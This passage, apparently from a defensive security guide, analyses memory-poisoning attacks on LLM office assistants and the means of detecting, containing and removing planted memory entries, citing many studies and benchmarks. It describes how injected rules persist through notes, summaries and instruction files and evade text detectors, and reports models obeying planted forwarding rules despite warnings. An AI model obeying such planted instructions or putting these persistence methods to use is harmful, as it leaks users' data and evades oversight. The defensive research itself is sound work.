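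The undefended result must also reproduce, and the defended and undefended runs must match until the defence starts to act. One version of GLM-4.7-Flash seemed to go from 100% to 0% with the filter that edits recalled notes. But in the first session, before the filter had anything to edit, the model saved four notes in the run without the filter and one in the run with it. Something else had changed, so Leong doesn't credit the filter with the improvement.

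Leong's main table only partly meets this standard. It treats seven of the nine models as reproducible, but the appendix reports that two of the seven, Qwen-3.5-9B and GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, stopped emailing the attacker even with no defence in place under a later version of the software that ran them. The result for removing recall is most reliable for the other five.

Checking each stage separately catches most of these problems. In another group of six models, removing the recall tool made five of them largely stop saving the rule in the first session, so their final rate of 0% had nothing to do with recall. The memory-tool bug had a similar effect. When Leong deliberately reintroduced the bug, GPT-5.1 went from emailing the attacker in 10 of 10 runs to 0 of 10, because the tool saved only the rule's name and discarded the rule itself. A developer who reads the saved note and the fetched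 text before counting emails would notice either failure.

### Recalled text can inform an action without authorising it

To decide whether to block a sensitive action, the application needs to know more than the order of tool calls. The simplest rule would block any email that follows a memory read, but Leong reports from related work that harmless tasks produce the same sequence of calls, and that detecting attacks this way gave false alarm rates of 24.7% to 57.6% across 13 models.

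Telling the model that a note is unreliable isn't enough either. When Leong marked recalled text as unvalidated, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini both still followed the forwarding rule it contained in all 50 runs. A stricter prompt told them to ignore forwarding rules from memory and use only addresses from the user's current message. GPT-5.1 obeyed this prompt every time, but GPT-4.1-mini never did. In a separate coding test, GPT-4.1-mini used cautious language in all 59 runs of one attack but still carried out at least part of the attack in every run. That count includes runs where it only read a file of secrets.

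Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, put the decision in code. Their system lets the model recall anything but refuses a sensitive action if the text behind it descends from an untrusted source. It works as follows:

1. When the agent saves an entry, the application records who wrote it and which earlier items were in the context window at the time. These are the entry's *parents*.
2. The application gives each parent a weight between 0 and 1 for how much it influenced the new entry.
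3. The new entry takes the worst trust level of any parent whose weight is above a threshold.
4. The application signs the record and adds it to a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.
5. When it fetches the entry later, it checks the signature and attaches the trust level to the text.
6. When the model asks for a sensitive tool call, a gate finds the recalled text that the call's arguments mention and checks its trust level.

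Trust runs from 0 for trusted text to 3 for text from outside, with 1 and 2 for entries derived from trusted and untrusted text. With *w* for the weight and *τ* for the threshold, the third step is

trust(entry) = max of trust(parent), over all parents with w > τ

The stranger's email starts at level 3. If the email has a weight of 1, Monday's note is also at level 3, and so is any procedure the assistant later derives from that note. On Thursday, the gate blocks the call because the outside address comes from level 3 text. A signature alone wouldn't block it, because a signature only verifies who wrote the note, and the assistant did write it.

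Besides refusing, the gate can ask the employee, remove the untrusted text and have the model try again, or replace the suspect value with one from a trusted source. Developers can also specify which sources may authorise each argument, so an invoice from a trusted billing system could supply a recipient even while a stranger's note is in the context window.

### What MemLineage blocks and what it costs

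Ouyang and Hou compared this design with three simpler ones, using scripted attacks and tasks. The "mixed" tasks involve sensitive actions with both trusted and untrusted text in the context.

| Design | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed | Mixed tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures only | 1 of 3 | 4 of 4 | Not reported |
| Recall removed | 3 of 3 | 0 of 4 | Not reported |
| No sensitive actions with untrusted text in context | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 13 |
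| MemLineage | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 9 of 13 |

These tests check only whether the logic works as intended, since the main ones used no live model and the attacks didn't adapt. The "recall removed" row is also a simplified stand-in for Leong's defence. Still, the last column supports checking individual values. An office assistant that reads mail has a stranger's text in its context most of the time, so a rule that blocked every email whenever such text was present would make it useless.

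The tests with live models were small. In a two-session version of the attack, gpt-5.3-codex made the harmful call in 5 of 20 runs without a defence and in none of 20 with MemLineage. For gpt-5.4-mini, the figures were 2 of 10 and none of 10. In six banking tasks, where the agent was set up to trust whatever its tools returned, the attacker got a transfer every time without the gate and never with it.

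Blocking the transfer didn't always let the agent finish the user's task. When the gate only refused calls, the agent completed two of the six banking tasks. It completed four when the gate removed untrusted text and had the model retry, but the gate blocked 31 calls because the model kept trying to follow the attacker's instruction. Replacing the suspect value also completed four tasks, with only four blocked calls. This result depended on the benchmark supplying the correct payment details. A real company would need invoices, contacts and customer records that its software can recognise as trusted.

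The added delay is tiny compared with a call to a language model, which usually takes hundreds of milliseconds. The median time was about 0.21 milliseconds to save an entry, 0.08 to verify one, and 0.72 to check and label eight fetched entries. These timings leave out the extra model call needed if a language model assigns the weights. They also leave out the work of deciding which sources may authorise which arguments, which is probably the larger burden.

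Assigning the weights is the weak point. The cheapest method gives every item in the context a weight of 1, so it can't miss a recorded parent but labels too much as coming from outside. A language model can be more selective, at the risk of losing the trail. Suppose its weights start at 0.9 and fall by 30% with each new summary of a summary:

0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31, 0.22

With a threshold of 0.3, the stranger's label remains for four steps and disappears at the fifth. Raising the threshold weakens the protection, though someone configuring it could easily assume the opposite.

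An entry counts as fully trusted when no parent's weight is above the threshold, or when the application never recorded the parent. Ouyang and Hou show that both gaps let a harmful action through. Their stricter setting refuses sensitive actions based on entries with no recorded parent, and counts every recorded parent however low its weight. However, the user's own reminders also have no parent, so they stop working for sensitive actions unless the user confirms them again. The stricter setting still seems the better default for an assistant that can send invoices.

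### Deciding the steps before reading the data

MemLineage examines an action after the model proposes it, whereas designs such as CaMeL (2025) separate an agent's *control flow*, meaning which tools it uses and in what order, from untrusted data. In the office, the application would plan the steps from the employee's request alone: find Hartley's latest invoice, look up its billing address, and send the invoice to that address. Text the assistant reads along the way could fill in a value but couldn't add a step or a second recipient. Monday's request would produce a plan to read the mail and summarise it, with no step for saving a note.

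Long-term memory complicates this separation because the system must treat it as either trusted or untrusted. If the planner reads the assistant's notes as trusted background, the stranger's rule can shape the plan despite the separation. If the planner ignores the notes, it also loses the useful note that Hartley wants its invoices as PDF files. Letting the planner see only notes with a trusted origin would solve this, but it requires the kind of ancestry record that MemLineage keeps.

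Fixed plans also work less well when the steps depend on what an email says, as when an employee asks the assistant to deal with whatever Hartley wants. A fixed plan by itself doesn't check values either, so it wouldn't catch the stranger's bank details on Hartley's invoice.

FIDES applies rules to trust and confidentiality labels while the agent plans, but it loses those labels between sessions. Ouyang and Hou suggest running it on top of MemLineage, which would supply labels that last, but they haven't tested the combination. They also describe NeuroTaint, which tracks the influence of untrusted text across sessions but doesn't sign its labels, so anyone who can write to the memory could change them. Another defence they describe, RTW-A, was proposed in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* and takes away an agent's riskier permissions after it reads a tainted file. This is simpler to enforce than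 tracing each value, but an assistant whose job is to read strangers' mail would be unable to send mail much of the time.

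## Restricting the session and its memory after a detection

Suppose the recipient check stops the copy of Hartley's invoice on Thursday. No data has left the company, but the stranger's rule is still in the session history, Monday's note and perhaps a saved procedure. The company has to decide how much of the assistant's work to interrupt and how much of its memory to withhold, usually before anyone knows whether the alarm is real.

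### The order of the first steps

1. Stop the pending action.
2. Copy the evidence to a place the assistant can't change.
3. Keep the flagged text out of the next turn.
4. Suspend memory writes.
5. Take away the tools that could do harm.
6. Revoke any passwords or keys that the session may have exposed.
7. Decide whether to end the session.

The company should stop the email first because it can't be taken back once sent. The company should also cancel anything else the assistant has queued, including work it has passed to other agents.

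The company has to copy the evidence before deleting anything. *AgentTracer* (2026) describes a tool that traces a harmful action back to the injected text, using the user's requests, the model's reasoning, and every tool call with its result. It identifies the web page or email that carried the instruction, the call that fetched it, and the malicious calls that followed. In one of its examples, the attack ends with a tool call that clears the agent's memory, so the company should keep the copy where the agent can't access it. The company should also copy the memory, including any record of where each note came from.

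Memory writes have to stop before the session ends, because closing Thursday's session could trigger a summary that stores the rule again. The suspension should cover automatic summaries and procedures as well as the notes the model chooses to save.

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* sorts tool calls by their outside consequences: reading, navigation, side effects, payments, and changes to passwords or secrets. The office assistant could keep its access to internal records and lose its other tools until someone has investigated. It should also lose the ability to open web pages, because a web address can carry data out.

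Revoking credentials makes sense if a key was in the context window or the assistant could have read one with a tool. Thursday's email contained an invoice and no keys, so the company can probably skip this step, which wouldn't remove the note anyway.

Whether to end the session depends partly on whether the model read the flagged text. If an input filter withheld an email from the model, the employee can carry on. If the model read it, the decision is less clear. *DriftNet* (2026), which proposes a log-based detector for agents, distinguishes attempted injections from successful ones, since an agent can read a planted instruction and resist it. Even if it resists, the text stays in the session's record, where the model may read it again.

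### Why a blocked message can come back

An application can refuse a message, show the employee an error and still keep the message in the session history. The model then reads the blocked message with the rest of the history at the next turn.

A filter that screens only new text will let the old message through, while one that screens the whole history will detect it each time and block every later turn, making the session unusable. Lowering the filter's sensitivity would let the employee continue, but the hostile text would still be in the session.

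The application should instead remove the text from the history before the next call, along with its traces, such as a reply that quotes the message or a tool call that contains the outside address. Many model interfaces require a result for every tool call, so the application may need to replace a deleted result with a neutral line saying only that it withheld the content. If the model's provider stores the conversation, the application also has to edit the stored version or start a new conversation.

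One ready-made tool for this is *Agent Memory Guard* from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes software security guidance. It includes a screened chat history for LangChain, a popular framework for building agents. The tool checks text when the agent writes to storage and again when it reads from it, so it can catch an old message that it missed at first. The second check uses the same detectors, though, so it will probably miss whatever the first one missed unless the company has since updated them.

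Developers should also check what a product does when a rule tells it to "block" an item. *How to Prevent AI Memory Poisoning*, a guide from Vectorize, which sells a memory system, explains that the free version of the company's screening tool accepts such a rule but removes only the matching parts and stores the rest. The paid version drops the whole item.

### Six resets and what survives them

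| Reset | What it removes | What survives | The note about invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop one turn | The flagged message and the reply to it | Other turns that repeat it, and everything in storage | Still active |
| Return to the last clean turn | Everything after a chosen point in the session | Notes, files and emails from the discarded turns | Still active |
| Restart with trusted instructions only | The whole session history | Long-term memory, the document store and the mailbox | Loads again |
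| Restart from a summary | The original wording of the history | Whatever the summary kept, and everything in storage | Loads again, and may also be in the summary |
| Switch off long-term memory | The model's access to its notes | The notes, and copies of their text elsewhere | Withheld |
| Wipe long-term memory | The notes | The document store, mailbox, backups and colleagues' memories | Deleted, with every useful note |

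Dropping a turn works well when the assistant has only just read a hostile email. It doesn't help on Thursday, because the application loaded the note at the start of the session, which also leaves no clean turn to return to. On Monday, the application could have returned to the turn before the assistant read the email, but that would not have undone the memory write.

Injected text can survive a restart if it has reached the instructions that the new session loads. Gadgil and colleagues saw GPT-5.2 move a planted instruction into a file that loads at the start of every session. The company should reload the system prompt and any instruction files from a copy that the assistant can't edit.

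Restarting a long session from a summary saves the employee from explaining everything again, but the summary can carry over the injected text without a record of where it came from, a problem that *Compaction Laundering* describes. Searching the summary for suspicious wording won't reliably fix this. According to *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, outside text can reappear as the user's history, an earlier preference or a confirmed procedure, so the attack can survive even if every explicit injected phrase is removed. It is safer to carry over the employee's own typed requests, word for word, and look everything else up again.

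Switching off long-term memory mid-session changes little if the model has already read the injected note, so the company also has to restart the session. Even then, the model may find the same text elsewhere. In Leong's tests, some models that lost their recall tool searched the document store and found the text there.

Wiping the memory is the most drastic option, but it may not remove everything. *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026), a privacy study, found that deletion had to cover both the raw entries and any derived material the system kept. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) reports that Cisco's attack on Claude Code reached the global settings for hooks, which are commands the program runs automatically. Deleting only the memory files would have left those settings in place.

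### The evidence that restarting isn't enough

In ordinary incident response, a company repairs the vulnerable component, changes the passwords and restarts the system. Singh and Singhal (2026) tested this sequence on agents with persistent memory. The unauthorised behaviour continued after all three steps and stopped only when they purged the memory. They conclude that purging should be a required step in incident response.

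Singh and Singhal's abstract gives no rates, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for how often a restart fails. The mechanism is hard to dispute, because a restart doesn't touch the storage that the agent reads from afterwards. The result also doesn't show that a company has to delete everything. Singh and Singhal compared standard remediation with a purge, and removing only the planted entries might also have stopped the behaviour.

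Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured in *MemSecBench* how often a planted memory entry does harm in a later session. They ran 310 attack cases on each of 24 combinations of agent, memory system and language model. The planted content persisted in memory in 84.2% of cases. When the agent later received an ordinary task, the attack produced the intended harm in 59.6% of the cases where the planting had worked.

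Chen and colleagues wrote the later tasks to bring up the planted subject, so the rate in everyday use would be lower. But an employee whose assistant fails while sending an invoice will probably restart it and repeat the request, which is the one most likely to bring the rule back. Asking the assistant to repair its own memory isn't dependable either. In the same study, agents removed the planted content and kept all the required useful entries in only 56.1% of cases.

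A restart that seems to work is also weak evidence that the memory is clean, because a planted entry can stay inactive. *Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a single crafted email plants a memory entry that acts only when the user discusses a sensitive topic.

### What a tool log can reveal about the source

To decide what to reset, the company needs to know whether the bad instruction came from the current session or from memory. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) examines whether a company can use a log of tool calls to determine which it was. The main tests used only the names, order and times of the calls.

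If an agent has to call a tool to read its notes, it can't use an address planted in them until it makes that call. Leong found no exceptions in 289 successful attacks of this kind, where the agent emailed data out or shared a document. No single test covered enough different scenarios to show that exceptions are rarer than one in ten. Still, if Thursday's log had contained no memory read before the email, an investigator would have had good reason to check that session's mail first.

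An earlier version of the study also claimed the reverse, that a memory read before an email identifies a memory attack, but Leong has withdrawn that claim. In seven of 20 sessions where the malicious instruction was in the user's prompt, the agent still read a note before sending the email. The raw logs for those sessions are missing from the public release, but the high false alarm rates in the larger tests also suggest that the signal is unreliable. Leong calculates that if 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of the alarms from this signal would be real.

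Adding a check for recipients outside the company didn't fix the method. In one test, the check alone flagged all 129 legitimate business emails to outsiders, and the method and check together still flagged 45%.

A missing memory read is informative only when the agent can't receive its notes any other way. Hermes, for example, copies its memory into the system prompt, so its log would show no read. Leong simulated automatic delivery by putting the attacker's address in the context. In that test, no memory read preceded the email in 14 of the 21 successful attacks with GPT-4.1. Developers can fix this by logging automatic retrieval as a separate event, and common telemetry standards already have a category for it.

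The contents of the calls are more useful than their order. A rule that matched any memory write followed by an email flagged 22 of 33 harmless sessions. But when Leong repeated an attack and recorded what the agent saved, the saved text was the attacker's instruction in all 37 successful attacks that the rule flagged. Someone investigating Thursday's email would therefore want the text of the note and Monday's log, which shows that the assistant saved the note after reading the stranger's message.

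### What the published policies recommend

OWASP's list of the ten main risks for agents includes memory and context poisoning (ASI06). The co-lead of that entry, who took part in Cisco's research, argues that memory, hooks and configuration files deserve the same scrutiny as credentials. This recommendation is supported by one case, without measurements. According to Vectorize, the entry calls for several layers of defence, including screening, a record of sources, integrity checks and monitoring.

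Agent Memory Guard is OWASP's reference implementation for the entry, and it gives more specific responses. Its policy file assigns one of four actions to each finding:

- *Allow* the text.
- *Redact* it, which removes the suspect part and keeps the rest.
- *Quarantine* it, which keeps the item but withholds it from the model until someone has reviewed it.
- *Block* it.

The sample policy blocks detected injections and changes to protected entries, redacts secrets, and quarantines items of unusual size. It allows everything else, which would probably include the stranger's short, ordinary sentence about invoices. The tool can also save copies of the memory for later rollback.

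Kiteworks' *AI Agents Are Being Hijacked Through Their Own Memory*, a blog post from a security vendor, relays Agent Memory Guard's published results, in which the tool caught 92.5% of attacks and raised no false alarms. It did much worse on a benchmark in *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for memory operations. The benchmark used 30 planted entries, many of them plausible falsehoods, and scored each recovery method from 0 to 1 on removing the planted entries, keeping useful ones and preventing the planted ones from returning. Agent Memory Guard's detectors scored 0.036, while deleting entries from untrusted sources scored 0.64. The two results are compatible because the detectors look for injection wording and leaked secrets. The results suggest that a company shouldn't use those detectors to decide which old notes are safe.

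Vectorize says its product screens only future writes, so switching screening on after an incident leaves every existing planted entry in place. The company also leaves it to the customer to decide whether to roll back the memory or disable the agent.

*Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results*, guidance from the research organisation RAND, recommends disabling, encrypting or purging stored memory when it is no longer needed. Its aims include protecting private data and preventing the reuse of tool outputs from earlier sessions. The control is applied routinely, without waiting for an alarm, so it can help against entries that nobody has noticed. RAND gives no measured results. A monthly purge would not have helped between Monday and Thursday. Encryption protects the notes from someone who steals the storage, but the assistant would still decrypt the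 planted note and read it.

| Source | Response | Evidence for the response |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP on ASI06 | Treat memory as part of the attack surface | One case |
| Agent Memory Guard | Allow, redact, quarantine or block | High published detection; 0.036 in the recovery test |
| Vectorize | Redact or block new writes | Product description only |
| RAND | Disable, encrypt or purge | None measured |
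| Singh and Singhal | Purge after an incident | Experiments, without published rates |

### A graded policy for the office assistant

None of these policies specifies how strong the evidence should be before a company discards useful memory. For the office assistant, the response could depend on what the company knows and what the assistant can do.

| What the company knows | The assistant can only read and reply | The assistant can also send data or direct money |
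|---|---|---|
| A filter flagged some text | Withhold the text and continue | Also refuse notes and actions that draw on it |
| A person confirmed an injection, but the assistant didn't follow it | Drop the turn and quarantine notes saved since | Restart with trusted instructions, and quarantine those notes |
| The assistant tried to follow it | Restart with memory off until someone has reviewed the notes | Also remove the sending tools and check colleagues' assistants |
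| The harmful action went through | Restart with memory off, and trace everything derived from the text | Also revoke exposed credentials and contact anyone affected |

A filter's score is weak evidence because legitimate text can look suspicious. An attempted action is much stronger evidence, particularly when the application can trace a value in it to an outsider. Even in the last row's case, the company should wipe the memory only if it can't tell which notes are affected and the possible harm outweighs the value of all the notes.

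Thursday's email belongs in the third row, on the right. The application stops the copy, saves the logs and notes, suspends memory writes and opens a new session with memory off. The employee can send Hartley's invoice by hand in the meantime. A reviewer then finds the outside address in Monday's note, traces it to the stranger's email and checks whether any colleague's assistant has the same rule.

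If an employee needs the assistant during the review, the company could give it a small set of notes that a person has already checked, such as Hartley's preference for PDF files. This takes more work than switching memory back on, but the company doesn't have to choose between full memory and none.

### False alarms and resets that an attacker wants

Because planted documents are rare, most alarms are likely to be false, and wiping an employee's stored memory after each one would mostly destroy useful notes. Some defences make false alarms even more common. Ahad and colleagues report that A-MemGuard, which relies on agreement among several validators, blocked 80% of legitimate compliance documents and missed half of the planted ones. They were comparing it with their own defence and used documents made to resemble real policies, so other companies might see a lower rate of false alarms.

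Quarantine makes a mistake reversible, but the assistant can't use a quarantined note while it waits for review. If the note is genuine and says who may receive an invoice, the assistant may send the invoice to the wrong person without it. The company should set a time limit for reviews and tell the employee which notes are quarantined.

A stranger who wants to disrupt the office can also cause false alarms deliberately by sending emails that look as hostile as possible. If each alarm switches memory off for a day, one such email every morning keeps it off permanently, and the attack succeeds even though the filter catches every message.

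A wipe might also help an attacker by removing legitimate records that would compete with a planted one. The hospital attack that Sunil and colleagues repeated worked far better on an empty memory than on one with a few legitimate records, so someone who can trigger a wipe before planting an entry may be more likely to succeed. Nobody in these studies tested that combination.

The graded policy limits this because an outsider's wording alone can trigger only small, reversible steps that affect the outsider's own text. To cause a restart, the attacker has to mislead a human reviewer or influence the assistant, and in the second case a restart is the right response. A person should approve any wipe.

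The company also has to verify the sender before it quarantines notes by source. Otherwise, an attacker could send hostile mail in Hartley's name and make the assistant lose everything it had learned about a real customer.

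## Removing planted entries and checking that they are gone

After Thursday's alarm, a reviewer traced the outside address to Monday's note and from there to the stranger's email. The assistant is still working without its memory. Before switching memory back on, the company has to remove the stranger's rule from every place it has reached, preferably without losing useful notes such as the one about Hartley's preference for PDF files.

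Few systems offer much help with removing planted entries or confirming their removal. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that only 27 of 435 works included a way to roll back an agent's state, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it took. The studies below do report results, mostly from small tests.

The clean-up has five steps:

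1. Find the first planted item.
2. Trace everything that derives from it.
3. Quarantine those items and save a record of how they are connected.
4. Choose a way to remove them, and apply it.
5. Test whether the harmful behaviour comes back.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also puts the third step before any deletion, so the repair doesn't erase the evidence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, lists what to record about each deletion: what triggered it, the evidence against the entry, the later claims and actions the entry affected, and the recovery steps. For the office assistant, the affected actions would include any invoice it sent between Monday and Thursday, since the stranger may have received a copy.

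### Finding the entry behind a failure

The office's log pointed to Monday's note. A company without such a log may know only that its assistant copied a stranger into an email. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find the responsible entries by rerunning the failure.

Their method starts from a harmful event, which consists of the user's request, the harmful output and the entries the agent retrieved. It removes one retrieved entry, reruns the request and checks whether the harm disappears:

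influence(entry) = harm with the entry − harm without it

In their tests, harm is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. A second score covers the whole memory and is high for an entry that contradicts others on the same subject. The method rescales both scores and combines them:

suspicion(entry) = 0.6 × influence + 0.4 × inconsistency

It then removes the entries with the highest suspicion.

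Tan and colleagues tested this against MINJA, the attack in which an ordinary user plants entries in a shared memory. In a question-answering task with GPT-4o, where planted entries made up 20% of the memory, the attack's success rate fell from 70% to 0%. In a shopping task, where planted entries made up 15%, it fell from 83.3% to 0%. Deleting the same number of entries at random made no difference. Across three models and both tasks, using only one of the two scores left the success rate between 28% and 50%.

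The result depends heavily on the weights. With GPT-4o on the question-answering task, the attack's success rate was 34% when the weight on influence was lowered from 0.6 to 0.4, and 29% when it was raised to 0.8. The 0.6 weight was the best in these same tests, so the method might not work as well on a new system. Tan and colleagues also report only the attack's success rate, so it isn't clear how many harmless entries the method deletes.

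The method stops working when planted entries reinforce one another.

| Task and share of memory planted | GPT-4o: attack success after clean-up | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Questions, 25% | 60% | 40% | 70% |
| Shopping, 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Shopping, 24% | 86.7% | 80% | 86.7% |

(For DeepSeek on questions at 20%, the study's main results give 10% instead of 0%.)

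Suppose the stranger's rule is in Monday's note, a saved procedure and a summary. Removing any one leaves two that still produce the same email, so all three get an influence of zero. Their inconsistency is also lower because they contain the same rule. Tan and colleagues suggest rolling back or cleaning the whole memory when planted entries are this dense.

However, the planted share of the notes on a subject may matter more than the planted share of the whole memory. If the assistant has 500 notes and the only three about invoices are planted, those three make up just 0.6% of the memory but all of its notes on invoices. An investigator who suspects this could remove all the entries containing the outside address together, then rerun the request. Any rerun should use a simulated email tool, or the test could leak another invoice.

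### Tracing what derives from it

The stranger's rule may have reached several places by now.

| Place | How the rule got there | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The email and the billing guide | The stranger sent them | Quarantine them, or the assistant may save the rule again |
| Monday's note | The assistant saved it | Remove it |
| Procedures for sending invoices | The assistant followed the note | Remove or rebuild them |
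| Session summaries | Compaction | Rewrite them from trusted material |
| Search indexes and caches | The application copied the text | Rebuild them from the cleaned store |
| Colleagues' notes and finance tickets | Other assistants read the guide or an earlier ticket | Trace what derives from each of them too |
| Backups | Routine copying | Make sure a later restore can't bring the rule back |

If the application recorded each entry's parents, as MemLineage does, code can follow those records from the email to everything that came from it. NeuroTaint, the system in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), instead saves source labels with each stored value and reloads them when a later session retrieves that value.

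*Always-On Agents* points out that deleting everything derived from an entry requires a record of what was derived from it, which lossy summaries destroy. If the trail has gaps, the company has to search for the outside address and for other wordings of the rule. It should also review everything the assistant saved in any session that had the email or a later copy in its context. This will include many harmless notes, which the company can release from quarantine after the review.

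### Five ways to remove planted entries

Suppose the employee asked the assistant on Tuesday to remember that Hartley wants PDF files. The available methods treat that note differently.

| Method | What it removes | What it requires | The note about PDF files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wipe | The entire memory | Nothing | Lost |
| Rollback | Everything saved after a chosen time | A copy from before Monday's email | Lost |
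| Deletion by source | Entries labelled as coming from outside | Correct source labels | Kept |
| Selective deletion | Planted entries and whatever derives from them | A complete record of derivation | Kept, unless it derives partly from the email |
| Revocation and replay | The same entries, and then it rebuilds the useful ones | That record and the original inputs | Kept or rebuilt |

*Rollback*, or restoring memory from an earlier copy, is simple if the company knows when the problem began. If it restores a copy from Monday evening that already contains the planted rule, the rule comes back. This can also happen months later if someone restores an old backup for an unrelated reason. *ClawMMU* (2026), which proposes a protected memory for agents, treats this as a problem particular to agent memory and aims to keep revocations in effect after a restore. A company can do something similar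 by storing its list of removed items outside the memory and reapplying it after every restore.

Rollback can also make an agent repeat actions. An assistant restored to Sunday's memory has no record of the invoice it sent on Tuesday, so it might send another. *Always-On Agents* describes how an agent that regenerates requests after a restore can duplicate irreversible actions or reuse a permission that had already been used up. The application therefore needs a log of completed actions that the rollback doesn't change.

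*Deletion by source* doesn't require anyone to recognise the planted text. It fails if a summary has already lost the label marking its content as coming from outside, as the tests in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* confirmed. It can also delete a lot of legitimate information, since much of what the assistant knows about customers comes from their emails.

*Selective deletion* keeps more of the memory, but a deletion command may remove nothing or remove too much. *memorywire*, which connects five memory systems through a common format, found that deleting an entry by its identifier had no effect on one of them, Cognee. Cognee doesn't return its own identifiers when it saves an entry, so the connecting software made up different ones. With three of the five systems, an expiry command with no conditions matched every entry, so a careless clean-up could delete everything. The format's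 recovery tool has a trial mode that lists what it would remove, and its deletions are reversible by default.

### Revocation and replay

Monday's session may have produced several notes at once, some planted and some useful. Deleting everything that derives from the email would remove them all. Uyar, in *Selective Revocation and Replay*, describes a method that deletes them and then reconstructs the useful ones:

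1. An investigator marks the first planted items.
2. The system follows the parent records to every memory entry or summary that derives from those items.
3. It withdraws ("revokes") all of them.
4. It reruns only the affected writes, without the planted inputs.
5. If it can't rerun them safely, it restores an earlier copy of the memory and reruns everything that came after.

The fifth step is to roll back to a saved copy and rerun the later work. This takes more resources than only restoring the copy, but it recovers useful notes that a plain rollback would lose.

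Uyar's main test combined eight chains of tasks with two kinds of memory (separate entries and a rolling summary) and two kinds of attack (explicit and stealthy), giving 32 attacked histories. Uyar ran six treatments on each, for 192 runs. Each chain had an attack in the first session and harmless work in the second, followed by the recovery. The third session tested whether the attack still worked, and the fourth tested whether the agent could still use facts it had learned earlier.

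These are the results for explicit attacks. The stealthy attacks rarely persisted even without a recovery, so they reveal little about the methods.

| Treatment | Attack still works | Accuracy on earlier facts | Model calls after detection: separate entries | Model calls after detection: rolling summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | Always | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Delete the first planted items | Never | 0 | 8 | 8 |
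| Full reset | Never | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Revoke without replay | Never | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Rollback and rerun | Never | 0.75 | 17 | 17 |
| Revoke and replay | Never | 0.75 | 9 | 17 |

Revoking without replaying was no better than a full reset, so the benefit came from rebuilding the entries. The eight calls made even with no recovery are probably the follow-up sessions. If so, replay added one call and rollback added nine.

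With rolling summaries, the method fell back to rollback every time. It does this when it can't use the inputs it has kept to undo the planted text's influence on a write. A rolling summary makes this likely because each version builds on the one before. For the office assistant, replay would therefore suit separate notes better than long session summaries.

The main test used a scripted agent rather than a language model. Uyar then ran two of the task chains with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, three times each without recovery and three times each with replay. The attack worked in all six runs without recovery. It failed in all six with replay, and the agent still remembered the earlier facts. In one chain, a malicious file had told the agent to consult a restricted document about travel expenses. The system revoked four items and reran two writes. The agent then used the public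 policy again and still remembered a contractor's expense limit. These runs didn't include rollback, so they don't show whether replay or rollback works better with a real model.

The method starts from planted items that are already known, which is its largest assumption. Uyar gives these items to the system, usually as a single read of a malicious file. A real reviewer has to find them, and if the reviewer marks the stranger's email but misses the billing guide, everything derived only from the guide will stay. Uyar's guarantee also requires complete records and assumes that rerunning a write on the same inputs gives the same result. A language model may word a note differently the second time or leave out a fact, so someone should check the rebuilt notes.

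### Scoring a recovery

A method that removes every planted entry may also destroy the memory. *memorywire* reports a score that takes both into account:

recovery score = [2 × E × U / (E + U)] × R

*E* is eradication, or how thoroughly the method removes planted entries. *U* is how much useful memory it keeps. *R* is resistance to re-emergence, or how well the method prevents planted entries from returning. All three run from 0 to 1. The part in brackets is the harmonic mean of *E* and *U*, which is low whenever either is low.

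Suppose a clean-up scores 0.9 for eradication, 0.6 for useful memory and 0.9 for resistance:

[2 × 0.9 × 0.6 / (0.9 + 0.6)] × 0.9 = 0.72 × 0.9 ≈ 0.65

| Illustrative case | E | U | R | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clean-up above | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| The same, but planted entries often return | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| Full wipe | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

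A full wipe and doing nothing would both score 0.5 on an ordinary average of E and U. Both score 0 on the harmonic mean, which is useful for comparing methods, but they aren't equally bad for a company. If the company's assistant can pay suppliers, a wipe is much better than leaving the planted entries in place.

The score comes from PurgeBench, a companion benchmark by Thamilvendhan Munirathinam, who also wrote *memorywire*. It plants 30 entries in five classes: direct, laundered, dormant, procedural and entangled. Deleting entries from untrusted sources did best of the seven recovery procedures, scoring 0.64 against 0.036 for Agent Memory Guard's detectors. It removed every class except the entangled entries, which mix a planted instruction with a legitimate fact.

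If the five classes are equal in size, removing four of them gives an eradication of 0.8, and the score could have reached 0.89 if nothing else had gone wrong. The actual score was 0.64, so the procedure probably also lost some useful memory or let some planted entries return, but *memorywire* doesn't report the score's components. The procedure selects entries by their source label, so the laundered entries it removed must still have had an untrusted label, which real summaries often lose.

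Munirathinam built the benchmark, the format and the recovery tool, and acknowledges that this is a self-evaluation. The code is public, so others can repeat the test. For now, the large gap between 0.64 and 0.036 is decent evidence that source labels help more than text detectors against plausible falsehoods, but the exact scores shouldn't carry much weight.

### When the agent cleans its own memory

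It would be convenient to ask the assistant to find and delete the bad notes itself, but agents often failed at this in MemSecBench, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues. Its averages over 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model show where the attacks and the repairs broke down:

| Check | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| The memory accepted a write | 91.1% of all cases |
| The planted content was in memory afterwards | 84.2% |
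| A later session also recalled it | 76.1% |
| It also influenced the agent's decisions | 53.7% |
| It also produced the intended harm | 50.3% |
| The repair removed the planted content | 86.3% of poisoned cases |
| The repair kept all the required useful content | 62.5% |
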